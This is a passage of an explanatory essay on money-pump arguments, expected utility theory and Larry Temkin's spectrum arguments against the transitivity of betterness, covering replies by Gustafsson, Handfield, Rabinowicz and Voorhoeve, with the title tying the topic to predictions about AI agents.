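# Larry Temkin, money-pump arguments and the case that AI agents will maximize expected utility

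## What is a money pump, and what is it meant to prove?

A money pump is a series of offers in which a person, following their own preferences at every step, pays for something they could have kept for free. In the standard examples, the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1950s over whether the mere possibility of such a loss shows that the preferences are irrational.

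Most theories of rational choice assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The money pump is the best-known argument for that assumption. It is also a standard objection to the moral philosopher Larry Temkin, who doubts that "all things considered better than" is transitive (Voorhoeve 2013, *Vaulting Intuition*). A related argument appears in predictions about the behavior of capable AI agents.

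### Preferences and their structure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* describes a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent, either a person or a group, ranks X above Y. An agent's preferences are complete when, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is not the same as being unable to compare the options. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will take the apple if it comes with a penny, but someone who cannot compare the two fruits may still be unable to decide.

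Cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, always violate transitivity. Preferences can also be intransitive without being cyclic, as when someone prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. The simple money pump doesn't work on this person, because they won't pay to swap A for C. The simple pump is therefore an argument against cyclic preferences, and extending it to a case for full transitivity takes extra steps.

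Cyclic preferences can arise from ordinary reasons. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a coffee drinker who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar, to keep their intake down. When the cups taste different, they prefer the sweeter one. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two lumps to three, and three lumps to one.

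### The professor and the dean

Gustafsson's main example is set in a dean's office in 1955. An academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank matters more to them than an extra $500. But they prefer C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary matters more to them than the difference in rank. The dean knows these preferences and is willing to swap contracts for $20 each time.

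| Trade | The academic gives up | The academic receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (full, $5,000) | C (assistant, $6,000) | $20 |
| 2 | C (assistant, $6,000) | B (associate, $5,500) | $40 |
| 3 | B (associate, $5,500) | A (full, $5,000) | $60 |

The academic now has the contract they walked in with and is $60 poorer. The dean is already nodding towards contract C again.

The bribe can be any size smaller than the margin by which the academic prefers each new contract. Gustafsson assumes that there is always such a margin, meaning that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y would give up something, perhaps very little, to have X instead. Without this assumption, a person could avoid being money-pumped by never being willing to give anything up. The bribe also doesn't have to be money. The argument only needs a version of A that is certainly worse in some respect the academic cares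 about and the same in every other, so an hour of their time would do as well as $20.

The story also works without anyone who means harm. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty replaces the dean with a kindly ice-cream seller who lets each customer name the fee. One customer, Jones, prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She keeps trading until she is back to the pint of vanilla she began with, with less money and better off in no respect.

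The example goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), which credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In it, a Mr. S. pays a $25 bribe to move from the assistant to the associate professorship, then another $25 for the full professorship. As he walks away satisfied, the department head calls him back and offers him the assistant professorship again. The story ends with that offer, before Mr. S. has completed the cycle.

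This may be because exploitation was not their main point. A few lines earlier, Davidson and colleagues had already argued on other grounds that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally. They held that a rational choice is the choice of an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers one of the other two. Gustafsson thinks it unclear whether they meant the bribery story to show that Mr. S. pays for what he could have kept. The name "money pump" came ten years later, in a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips, but the idea is older than both papers. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that a cunning bettor could arrange a sure loss for anyone whose behaviour violated certain axioms of probability and preference.

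### The argument, and where critics attack it

Set out in steps, the standard argument runs as follows.

1. A person with cyclic preferences who acts on them accepts each trade in the series.
2. The trades together leave that person with what they had at the start, minus some money.
3. Rational preferences would never lead an otherwise rational person, who knew about all the offers in advance, to pay for what they could have kept for free.
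4. So cyclic preferences are irrational.

The argument requires the agent to know the offers in advance, because losing money to someone with better information is not a sign of irrationality.

But that same condition allows the most common reply, which is to deny premise 1. Suppose the academic knows that the dean will make exactly three offers. They can then work backwards from the last. If they held B, they would pay to get A, so accepting the second trade would leave them with A and $60 down. Refusing it would leave them with C and only $20 down, which they prefer, so they would refuse. Knowing this, they accept the first trade, because they would rather pay $20 for C than keep A, and they pay nothing more. Gustafsson concedes that such foresight defeats the standard pump, though he and others have built pumps that work on people who reason this way.

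The philosopher Edward McClennen also criticized Premise 1, arguing that an agent can resolve at the outset to avoid any trades that end in exploitation, and then keep to that resolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes another way out, which is that the pump works only if each swap remains worth some payment to the agent, no matter how much the agent has already paid. An agent who is unwilling to pay a third time loses only the first two payments.

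A critic can also deny premise 2 by arguing that the person never returns to the same thing. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. These preferences look like a cycle, but Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, though not when the alternative is Rome. If staying at home counts as a different option in each case, his preferences contain no cycle.

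That seems right about Maurice, but there must be limits on relabelling options. Otherwise "contract A" and "contract A after two swaps" could also count as different options, and no possible sequence of choices would be cyclic. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. A person may reasonably care about cowardice, so Maurice can draw his distinction. The academic would have to explain what, apart from the $60, makes the contract different the second time.

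A more practical objection to premise 3, the step from exploitability to irrationality, is that very few people ever meet a dean like this one. Defenders mostly reply that the loss is only a symptom of irrationality. Levy quotes David Lewis on the Dutch book, the parallel argument about betting odds, in which a bookmaker places bets that together guarantee the victim a loss. Lewis granted that there aren't many "sneaky Dutchmen" around, but his point was that a person open to such a book has contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction. Gustafsson similarly argues that if certain preferences would force someone to behave irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet.

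If exploitation is only a symptom, though, defenders should be able to describe the underlying defect without it. Gustafsson tried to do this in a 2013 paper by dropping the trades and having Mr. S. choose once from all three jobs. Whichever job he picks, he prefers another. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had originally argued something close to this. Levy objects that the argument assumes a person's preferences between pairs also govern their choice among three. Mr. S. might treat the three-way choice as a new question and settle it some other way, and then he needn't be dissatisfied with the result.

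Levy has found a real gap in the argument, but his solution raises a problem. If Mr. S.'s preference for A over B stops counting once C is available, it is no longer obvious that he prefers A to B all things considered. He may just have a habit of picking A when those are the only two options.

### Expected utility theory

Money pumps have a larger job than ruling out circles. Gustafsson uses them to defend expected utility theory, the standard account of rational preference under uncertainty. Take an outcome to be a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about, and a prospect to be a range of possible outcomes with a probability for each. According to the theory, there is some function $u$, which gives each outcome a number, such that for any prospects $X$ and $Y$

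$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_{o} u(o)\,p_X(o) \;\geq\; \sum_{o} u(o)\,p_Y(o).$$

Here $X \succsim Y$ means that the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $p_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in prospect $X$. In words, the agent ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average utility. The numbers don't measure pleasure. They represent the agent's preferences, and for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes such numbers exist whenever those preferences satisfy four axioms:

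- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y, when the alternative prize is the same in both gambles.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefer Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

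Independence is the least obvious of these. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Each preference sounds sensible, but no utility function fits both. If getting nothing has utility zero, the first preference implies that $u(\$1\text{M})$ is more than half of $u(\$3\text{M})$, while the second implies that it is less than half. His example of violating continuity is a person who would like a second candy bar but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however tiny, to get it.

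Preferences that follow the formula must be transitive, because it assigns each prospect a single number that depends on that prospect alone, and "greater than" is transitive for numbers. If, of the three contracts, A has a utility of 3 and B has a utility of 2, then C's utility has to be below 2, because the academic prefers B to C, and above 3, because they prefer C to A. Other numbers fail in the same way. Peter Fishburn and other decision theorists have worked on theories in which transitivity fails, but such theories cannot rank options by giving each one its own number.

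Gustafsson claims to have a compelling money-pump argument for each of the first three axioms, but only "almost" one for continuity. His case for full transitivity assumes completeness, though his case against cycles does not. Someone who thinks that some options are not comparable can therefore accept that cycles are irrational without accepting the rest.

### Preference and betterness

So far the argument has been about what people prefer, but Temkin's doubts are about which outcomes are better. These are easy to confuse. The claim that a rational person's preferences are transitive is different from the claim that the relation "better than" is transitive, which could be true even if everyone's preferences were cyclic. For example, there may be a fact about which of the three jobs would be best for Mr. S., in which case at least one of his preferences is mistaken.

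A money pump can count against circular betterness only indirectly, because people lose money in it by acting on their preferences. To connect preferences to betterness, a critic needs an assumption about how rational people respond to value. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield supplies one that many philosophers would find natural: a rational agent tries to judge accurately which outcomes are better and, other things being equal, acts to bring about one that is no worse than any other available. If betterness were circular, someone who judged it accurately would be in the same position as the academic in the dean's office.

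One could reject this connection by holding that rational people must keep their preferences free of cycles when they choose, even if the values they are responding to contain cycles. The money pump by itself doesn't refute this view, but the view is uncomfortable, because in at least one comparison a person who saw such values correctly would have to lack a preference for the option they knew to be better.

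Other arguments for transitivity apply to betterness more directly. In 1976 Davidson compared preference with length, and asked what it would mean to measure length with a number if "longer than" were not transitive. He was writing about "preferred to", but a philosopher can make the same point about "better than" without mentioning trades. So refuting the money-pump argument is not enough to show that betterness can be intransitive.

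Handfield restates the money pump as an argument about value with two premises. The first is that if betterness is not transitive, then rationality might require an agent to accept a series of money-pump trades. The second is that accepting such a series is clearly irrational. The conclusion is that betterness is transitive. Handfield reports that Temkin rejects the first premise because he thinks a person can believe that each trade leads to something better without being rationally required to make every trade.

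## What does Temkin argue, and how does he answer the money pump?

Temkin's doubts about transitivity came from population ethics rather than the theory of choice. In a 2022 interview on Ben Yeoh's podcast Then Do Better, he traced them to 1977, when he was a graduate student thinking about three imaginary worlds described by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In world A, everyone has a wonderful life. World A+ has the same people, just as well off, plus a second group whose lives are good but less so. World B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, at a level above the average in A+ but below the level in A. Parfit gave strong arguments that A is better than B, that B is better than A+, and that A is not better than A+. These claims can't all be true if transitivity holds, so Parfit concluded that one of them must be rejected. Temkin wondered whether to reject transitivity instead.

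He took the idea to Parfit and to two other leading moral philosophers, Thomas Nagel and Tim Scanlon, and all three told him it couldn't be right. He published it anyway in 1987. That article set the philosopher Stuart Rachels thinking, and in 1993 he devised the first "spectrum argument" against transitivity. Temkin's best-known argument is a version of it.

### The spectrum argument

Temkin's article *Rethinking the Good* (2014), which introduces his 2012 book of the same name, starts from two questions. The first is whether it would be better for you, or someone you love, to have a pain of a certain intensity for a certain time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter, more intense pain.

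The other question concerns two very long lives. One contains fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of the most excruciating torture imaginable. The torture does no lasting damage, and a pill afterwards erases the memory of it. The other life contains sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone chooses the life with sixteen bites, however long the two lives are.

Now imagine a series of long lives, each with fifteen bites a month in the background. Life $L_1$ adds the two years of torture. $L_2$ adds four years of pain almost as bad, $L_3$ adds eight years of pain almost as bad as that, and so on. By the last life, $L_n$, the extra pain is no worse than one more mosquito bite a month, but it lasts for most or all of the life. The usual answer to the pain question ranks each life above the next, while the usual answer to the mosquito question ranks the last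 life above the first:

$$L_1 \succ L_2 \succ L_3 \succ \dots \succ L_n, \quad \text{but} \quad L_n \succ L_1.$$

Here $\succ$ means "is better than, all things considered". If that relation is transitive, $L_1$ is better than $L_3$, $L_4$, and so on down to $L_n$. Two years of torture would then be better than one extra mosquito bite a month, which most people find absurd.

In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield points out that Temkin never identifies the three lives for which transitivity fails. If the judgments are right, three such lives must exist. Let $L_k$ be the first life in the series that $L_1$ is not better than. Then $L_1$ is better than $L_{k-1}$, and $L_{k-1}$ is better than $L_k$, but $L_1$ is not better than $L_k$.

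Temkin names the principles behind the two answers. The First Standard View is that a more intense pain for a shorter time is generally better than a less intense pain for a longer time, if the difference in intensity is small enough and the difference in duration is large enough. The Second Standard View is that an intense pain for a significant time is generally worse than a much milder pain for almost any length of time, if the intense pain would seriously damage one's life and the mild pain would hardly affect it. People add up pain, multiplying intensity by duration, when they apply the First View but not when they apply the Second.

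The philosopher Oscar Horta suggested that these two views contradict each other. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, answers that they would do so only if they ranked some pair of lives in opposite ways. They never do, because the First View applies only to pains of similar intensity and the Second only to pains of very different intensity. He compares "better than" with "is in love with". John can love Mary, and Mary can love Tim, without John loving Tim. The judgments about the lives become inconsistent only when someone adds that "better than" is transitive.

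Temkin's argument also differs from the old puzzle about the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to make a difference. That puzzle depends on differences too small to notice. In *Reply to Persson* (2014), Temkin stresses that people notice the difference at each step in his series and prefer the earlier life to the later one.

### How strong is the evidence for the two views?

To support his claim that most people hold both views, Temkin cites informal polls of his lecture audiences. At a 2012 lecture in Barcelona, all of the roughly forty people gave the usual answer to the pain question, and all but one did so for the mosquito-bite question. He has put such questions to thousands of people and estimates that more than 95% gave the usual answer to each. He adds, half in jest, that the dissenters are mostly being difficult or haven't understood.

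These figures are a speaker's estimates about people who came to hear philosophy, so they can't show what the public thinks. Voorhoeve knew of only one study of the parallel case, in which benefits are traded off between different people. In that study, by Cowell and colleagues in 2010, only a minority of respondents held both kinds of judgment.

The pain question also has a weakness as evidence, because Temkin doesn't specify how bad the pains are or how long they last. He treats the answer as a general truth about pains of every intensity and duration, but someone who agrees with it may not have considered each step of the series, and the argument fails if even one step is wrong. Handfield considers this the easiest premise to doubt for that reason. Temkin grants that the First View may have exceptions, but he needs only one series in which it has none.

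The durations are also so long that it's hard to trust anyone's intuitions about them. In a version that Michael Huemer gives on his blog Fake Nous, the first pain lasts one year and the duration doubles ninety-nine times, so the last pain lasts $2^{99}$ years, more than $10^{29}$. Temkin replies that similar arguments arise with many people living at the same time. In the version that Voorhoeve sets out, the series runs from curing one young person of a terminal illness, through curing a larger number of people of quadriplegia, to curing a vast number of headaches. This version avoids the long lives but still relies on large numbers. Handfield's own series handles this problem better. It has only twelve members, running from a month of excruciating torture through food poisoning, flu and a sprained ankle to a mosquito bite, and it doesn't require the claim that torture is worse than a mosquito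 bite of any duration.

Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by their sum of well-being, would reject the Second View and accept that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture. To show how hard this is to accept, Temkin describes a case in which a vast number of people each get one extra lick of a lollipop, and an innocent person suffers agony for years and then dies. A total utilitarian must say that enough licks would outweigh the agony and death.

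In the Then Do Better interview, he also used an analogy to explain why small pains don't add up. If you pile straws on a camel, its back eventually breaks, but it never will if you blow each straw away before adding the next. A bite that stops itching before the next one arrives is like a straw that has blown away. By the same reasoning, though, the years of a long illness wouldn't add up either, since each is over before the next begins, and the First View requires them to add up. Temkin could reply that severe pains damage a life as a whole in a way that itches do not, but then that difference, rather than the gaps between the pains, would explain why small pains don't add up.

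### Two accounts of what makes an outcome good

Temkin thinks that whether "better than" is transitive depends on a deeper question about goodness. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on features of that outcome. In principle, one could examine the outcome by itself, weigh its equality, freedom, well-being and whatever else matters, and give it a score. A is then better than B exactly when A's score is higher. Betterness must therefore be transitive, for the same reason that preferences are in expected utility theory. The view also implies that how A compares with B never depends on a third option, and that if A and B are equally good, they compare in the same way with everything else.

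On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in judging an outcome, or how much they matter, can depend on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose $L_1$ involves pain of intensity 100 for 2 years, $L_2$ pain of intensity 95 for 4 years, and $L_n$ pain of intensity 1 for 10,000 years. When we compare $L_1$ with $L_2$, it seems right to multiply intensity by duration, which makes $L_1$ better because it contains 200 units of pain rather than 380. Multiplying would also favor $L_1$ over $L_n$, by 200 to 10,000, but most people instead ask how badly the pain damages the life, and they judge $L_1$ to be worse.

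The difference can be written in symbols, though these are not Temkin's own. Instead of a single score, A has a score $g(A \mid B)$ when B is the alternative. "A is better than B" means that $g(A \mid B) > g(B \mid A)$, and "B is better than C" means that $g(B \mid C) > g(C \mid B)$. Neither inequality contains $g(A \mid C)$ or $g(C \mid A)$, so they don't determine how A compares with C. Temkin emphasizes that "better than" remains asymmetric, so if A is better than B in a given context, B is not better than A in that context.

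The Essentially Comparative View allows transitivity to fail, but to show that it does fail, Temkin needs particular cases. Some of his cases involve neither torture nor vast numbers of years. One uses his Narrow Person-Affecting View, which says that we should do the best we can for the people who will exist whatever we choose. We should ignore anyone whose existence depends on our choice, except that we should avoid harming them. A person counts as harmed only if they would have been better off in another available outcome. Suppose ten billion people at a well-being level of 1,000 are considering two plans, each of which would create ten billion more people with lives well worth living.

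| Option | Existing people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1,000 | none |
| Plan 1 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Plan 2 | 800 | 1,100 |

Plan 1 is better than changing nothing, because the existing people gain and the new people are not harmed. Changing nothing is better than Plan 2, because the existing people would lose under it. Transitivity implies that Plan 1 is better than Plan 2. But if those two plans are the only options, both groups will exist either way, so their interests count equally and the plans are equally good.

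This example has only three options, so it is clear where transitivity goes wrong. How persuasive it is depends on the Narrow Person-Affecting View, which Temkin concedes is implausible in many other cases. He also allows that some people will redescribe his examples so that transitivity "fails to apply" to them and is not, strictly speaking, false.

Other philosophers think betterness could be intransitive without being comparative in Temkin's sense. Ingmar Persson argued that the spectrum judgments are compatible with a version of the Internal Aspects View. In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin says he would welcome this result, since it would make his conclusion harder to avoid, but he can't see how it could be true. If X and Z have different values, then Y, whose value depends on Y alone, can't be equal to both. In *Sources of transitivity*, Muñoz (2022) argues that transitivity can fail even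 when values never change with context, if those values have several dimensions that don't simply add up. If Muñoz is right, the spectrum cases may count against transitivity without supporting the Essentially Comparative View.

### Is transitivity true by definition?

Many philosophers have thought that all of this is irrelevant, because "better than" is transitive by definition. John Broome holds this view, and Nagel, Scanlon and Parfit once did. Huemer holds it too, because he takes "better" to mean having a higher degree of goodness.

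Temkin allows that use of the words, but he considers another sense, which he calls "reason-involving", more important. In this sense, "A is better than B" means that an impartial judge who weighed every factor relevant to comparing the two would have most reason to favor A. Whether those factors stay the same from one comparison to the next is then a question about values, which a definition can't settle.

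This seems right. If Broome reserves "better than" for a transitive relation, we can still ask whether there is more reason to want sixteen bites a month than two years of torture, and the same puzzle arises about reasons. But Temkin's reply shows only that transitivity could be false, and gives no reason to think that it is.

### The juggler

For many years Temkin argued that "all things considered better than" is not transitive, but he now describes those claims as too strong and misleading. He thinks he has a set of impossibility arguments, each of which shows that several attractive claims can't all be true. In the spectrum argument, these claims are transitivity and the two Standard Views. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile and valuable balls in the air. The juggler has to let one fall, but he can't bear to lose any of them, so he keeps catching the one that is falling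 and letting another go.

Horta objected that giving up transitivity is pointless because it doesn't solve the problem. Someone who must choose a life from the spectrum and wants the best one is no better off after learning that the ranking runs in a circle. Temkin largely agrees, but denies that this is a reason to keep transitivity. He is trying to find out what is true, and some of our questions may not have the kind of answer we hoped for.

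Horta also thought that intransitive values would count in favor of moral anti-realism, and Parfit had told Temkin that his arguments, if sound, were the most skeptical challenge to moral realism since Hume. Temkin answers with *Sophie's Choice*, the novel in which a mother must choose which of her two children the Nazis will murder. Some realists believe she acts wrongly whichever child she saves. They don't conclude that she has no reasons, since she clearly has reason not to let both children die. Temkin says a circular ranking might likewise reflect the real structure of our reasons rather than a lack of them.

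### His replies to the money pump

A critic can turn the spectrum into a money pump by running it in reverse. Handfield describes a person who starts with the mildest and longest pain and can pay a small amount to swap it for one that is slightly worse but much shorter. By the First Standard View, this swap is an improvement, and so is every later one until the person reaches the torture. By the Second View, they should then pay to swap the torture for the mild pain they had at the start.

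In a passage Handfield quotes from the 2012 book, Temkin says a money pump can show at most that it is sometimes irrational to keep nontransitive preferences and also to "repeatedly act on" them. This can be irrational, for example, for people with an overarching aim that their lives go well, because going broke would frustrate that aim. If people lack that aim, or don't let themselves act on the preferences, Temkin finds it hard to see how the mere possibility of a pump could make them irrational.

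Handfield reports Temkin's argument that only dubious rules would require such a person to accept every trade. One is local maximization, the rule that if one of the options in front of you now is better than all the others, you should take it. People who followed that rule could never make a short-term sacrifice for a long-term gain. Handfield agrees, and adds that they would presumably never have reason to quit smoking or study hard. The smoking example isn't decisive, since a smoker could count the later damage as part of what they are choosing now. But that reasoning also helps Temkin, since the academic in the dean's office can count where the trades will lead as part of each choice.

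Rachels gives a similar reply, which Handfield also quotes. Rachels says that trading around the circle seems irrational because it would be like putting dollar bills down the garbage disposal, and that a rational agent wouldn't do it for the same reason. The objection assumes that a rational agent will always prefer what is better and act on that preference, but Rachels says that anyone who gives up transitivity would give up this assumption too.

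These replies show that someone can believe in circular betterness without going broke. Handfield objects that Temkin rejects one rule of choice without supplying another. The natural replacement is to choose, from everything one could end up with, an option that is not worse than any other. But in the spectrum every option is worse than some other, so an agent with this rule might choose at random and might get the torture. They would have lost no money and would not have acted repeatedly on cyclic preferences, but their choice would still be absurd.

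Temkin doesn't mention the money pump in his reply to Horta, but the reply suggests two answers he could give. The first is that there may be no satisfactory rule, unwelcome as that is. The second, more promising answer uses his point that on an Essentially Comparative View, an outcome can have one value when it has a single alternative and a different value when a third option is available. So ranking the lives in pairs may not settle which to choose when all are available, and there could then be decisive reason to avoid the torture. This is a reconstruction, and it is incomplete because it leaves open which of the remaining lives the agent should choose.

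Giving up transitivity would also undermine an ordinary way of making decisions. Temkin gives the example of a buyer with seven cars on a shortlist, who test-drives two, discards the worse one, compares the better one with the next car, and continues until one is left after six comparisons. He admits that this method is safe only if transitivity holds. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. A buyer who starts with A and B ends up with C, one who starts with B and C ends up with A, and one who starts with C and A ends up with B. The order of the test drives determines which car they buy, even if no dealer exploits them.

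### What follows for expected utility theory

Temkin says that if we gave up transitivity, we would have to reject or substantially revise game theory, decision theory and much of modern economics, because transitivity is one of the axioms of expected utility theory. We would also have to rethink our idea of practical rationality. This claim is conditional and doesn't commit him to giving up transitivity.

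He was blunter in the 2022 interview with Then Do Better. He said that his book had challenged "at least three" of the theory's most fundamental axioms, that there is very powerful reason to think they are not true, and that if they are not, neither is the theory. He didn't list the three in that answer. In his 2014 article, he questions transitivity and two other principles, the irrelevance of third options and the rule that equally good outcomes compare the same way with any other outcome. Of these, only transitivity is among the four axioms that Gustafsson defends. The irrelevance of third options differs from the independence axiom, which concerns gambles.

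Temkin is right that if transitivity is false, so is expected utility theory. But the theory is about preferences and his examples are about which outcomes are better, so he has to assume, roughly as his money-pump critics do, that a rational person's preferences follow the value of the outcomes. If he weakens that assumption much to escape the pump, he also weakens his case against the theory. His reply in the 2012 book doesn't weaken it that far, because the person he describes may keep the circular preferences and only refrain from acting on them repeatedly. If that is rational, expected utility theory is wrong about what people may prefer, though such a person's choices might still look like those of someone who maximizes expected utility.

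## Do stronger money pumps and other objections defeat Temkin's position?

The academic in the dean's office could stop the pump by looking ahead, and so can someone who accepts the rankings in Temkin's spectrum. Let A be the life with two years of torture, C the life with sixteen mosquito bites a month, and B a life in between, with a milder pain that lasts much longer. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. (The full spectrum may need many more lives to complete the circle, but three are easier to follow.)

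The agent starts with A. An exploiter will offer to swap A for C, then C for B, and finally B plus $1 for A. An agent who knows the whole series can use backward induction, working out what they would choose at each later step before choosing now. Like the academic, they see that a second trade would lead them to pay to get A back, so they make only the first. They end up with sixteen bites a month and have paid nothing.

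### A pump that works on people who look ahead

Foresight helps this agent because the exploiter goes away after a refusal. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz describes an exploiter who instead repeats any offer the agent turns down, for three rounds in all. In the last round the agent accepts any swap offered, since nothing will follow it. If they refuse in an earlier round, they make one fewer swap and finish one place further back in the circle, with a life they like less. So they accept every offer and end up paying for the life they had at the start.

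But this agent has to predict what they would do after refusing, which would itself have been a mistake. Someone who has just made one mistake may have reason to expect another. Gustafsson avoids this problem with his Upfront Money Pump, in which the exploiter asks for the money first. The agent again starts with A and knows all the offers in advance.

| Step | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
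|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps A, pays $1, and the offers end | Goes on to step 2 |
| 2 | Gets B, and the offers end | Goes on to step 3 |
| 3 | Gets C | Keeps A for free |

At step 3 the agent would take C, because they prefer it to A. Refusing at step 2 would therefore lead to C, and they prefer B to C, so they would take B. Refusing at step 1 would therefore lead to B, and they prefer A to B even at a cost of $1, so they pay $1 and get two years of torture. They could have had the torture for nothing by refusing all three offers, or sixteen mosquito bites a month by refusing the first two and accepting the third.

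Here the agent never has to assume that they will choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose they could reach step 3 without choosing irrationally. They would take C there, so refusing B at step 2 would have been irrational after all. Now suppose they could reach step 2 without choosing irrationally. They would take B there, so refusing to pay at step 1 would have been irrational, which leaves paying at once as the only rational choice.

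The same reasoning works on a circle of any length. On Temkin's full spectrum, the exploiter would first charge $1 for keeping the torture and then offer each of the milder, longer pains in turn. Gustafsson also describes a version in which the agent loses more than $1,000,000, provided small sums of money don't change the agent's preferences.

Apart from the preferences themselves, the argument relies on the principles behind the simpler pump: a preferred option would still be preferred if it were slightly worse, it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could keep for free, and preferences that force an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. It also relies on backward induction and on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point,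 not on earlier plans or lost opportunities.

One might object that paying at step 1 looks sensible for someone who knows what they would do next. Gustafsson agrees that it does, but he is criticizing the agent's preferences, which are why the agent can't count on getting A for free.

This pump weakens Temkin's reply that it can be irrational to keep nontransitive preferences and "repeatedly act on" them, because here the agent acts on them only once. He also suggested that people might not let themselves act on such preferences at all. Here, that would require the agent to turn down B at step 2 despite preferring B to C.

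Dougherty's "deluxe" pump doesn't need backward induction. Jones now starts with a pint of each of three flavors, and each trade gives her something she prefers, whatever she does about the other two. She makes all three trades and ends up with the same three pints and less money. This works only if her preference between two flavors doesn't depend on what else is in her freezer. Dougherty concedes that the argument doesn't cover preferences between indivisible alternatives. Nobody can own three whole lives at once, so the pump poses little threat to Temkin's spectrum.

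### Making a plan and keeping to it

An agent who could make a plan and stick to it would escape the Upfront Money Pump. They would resolve at step 1 to refuse twice and take C, and then refuse B at step 2 even though they preferred it. This is resolute choice, the policy McClennen recommends.

Gustafsson's main objection is that an agent's preferences are supposed to include everything they care about. If they prefer B to C at step 2, all things considered, then choosing C is irrational. The plan made sense at step 1 because it saved them from paying for torture, but by step 2 they no longer face that risk.

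A defender could say that adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that they no longer want B. But then the agent has avoided the loss by giving up their cyclic preferences, which is what the money-pump argument is meant to show they should do. Or the plan might make it impossible for the agent to accept B. That requires a way for them to bind themselves in advance, which the original problem didn't include and which an exploiter could make too expensive to use.

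Rabinowicz is more sympathetic and thinks this kind of self-control is real and worth having. But he doesn't think rationality requires it, because what is rational for someone now depends on their present beliefs and values. This isn't enough to defend Temkin's position, since a rational person with circular preferences may lack self-control and still end up paying for the torture. Rabinowicz accepts this result but denies that it shows the preferences are irrational.

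### Two lives or three?

Levy argued that pairwise preferences don't settle a choice among three options. He aimed this at Gustafsson's earlier argument, in which Mr. S. chooses once from three jobs, but it may help Temkin more against the Upfront Money Pump.

Gustafsson treats step 2 as a choice between B and C, because the agent predicts they would take C at step 3. But the agent could still get A by refusing everything, so all three lives are available at step 2. If the value of an outcome depends on its alternatives, the agent might rank C highest when all three are available but rank B above C when those are the only two. They would then refuse to pay, refuse B, and take C. They would be acting on their preferences at every step. They would also respect Decision-Tree Separability, because they consider only lives they can still reach.

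This is a better way out than resolute choice, but a different pump can exploit this agent. Suppose they start with C. The exploiter lets them swap it for A, pay $1 to keep C for good, or wait. If they wait, A disappears and they can swap C for B. With A gone they prefer B to C, so they know they would make the swap. But for now A is still available, and they rank C above B. If they prefer C to B strongly enough, they will pay $1 to keep it, although they could have kept it for free by waiting and then refusing B.

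This agent is less clearly irrational, because they are guarding against a change of mind, like a smoker who pays someone to lock up the cigarettes. Rabinowicz compares a person at different times to a married couple with shared property. Suppose she would pay to swap z for x or x for y, and he would pay to swap y for z. A trader can then take them from z to x to y and back to z, charging for every swap, although neither has circular preferences. The comparison suits this case well because the agent has different preferences at different times. A critic can still ask why losing the option of torture should change anyone's mind about B and C, since neither of them has changed.

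### Describing the outcomes more finely

Another way to avoid the circle is to say that "A when I could have had C" is a different outcome from "A when I could have had only B". An agent who cares about such differences could also refuse to pay at step 1, because they think paying for A is worse when they could have kept it for free.

Gustafsson tests whether two outcomes are separate by asking whether a rational person could prefer one to the other. This test allowed Maurice to care about cowardice, but Gustafsson thinks it does not allow an agent to care for its own sake about having paid for A. His reason is that the agent knows their own preferences would stop them from keeping A for free, so they should treat that opportunity as already lost.

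Voorhoeve uses finer descriptions to defend transitivity itself. Suppose we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. He proposes a rule on which a person's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. We then satisfy the greatest total of claims that count. On this rule, the 10,000 can take priority over the one, and the billions over the 10,000, while the one still takes priority over the billions, because very slight impairments don't count when someone's life is at stake.

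This looks like a circle until we include in each outcome whether the claims count. The ranking, from best to worst, is then:

1. Save the billions, when their claims count.
2. Save the 10,000.
3. Save the one.
4. Save the billions, when their claims don't count.

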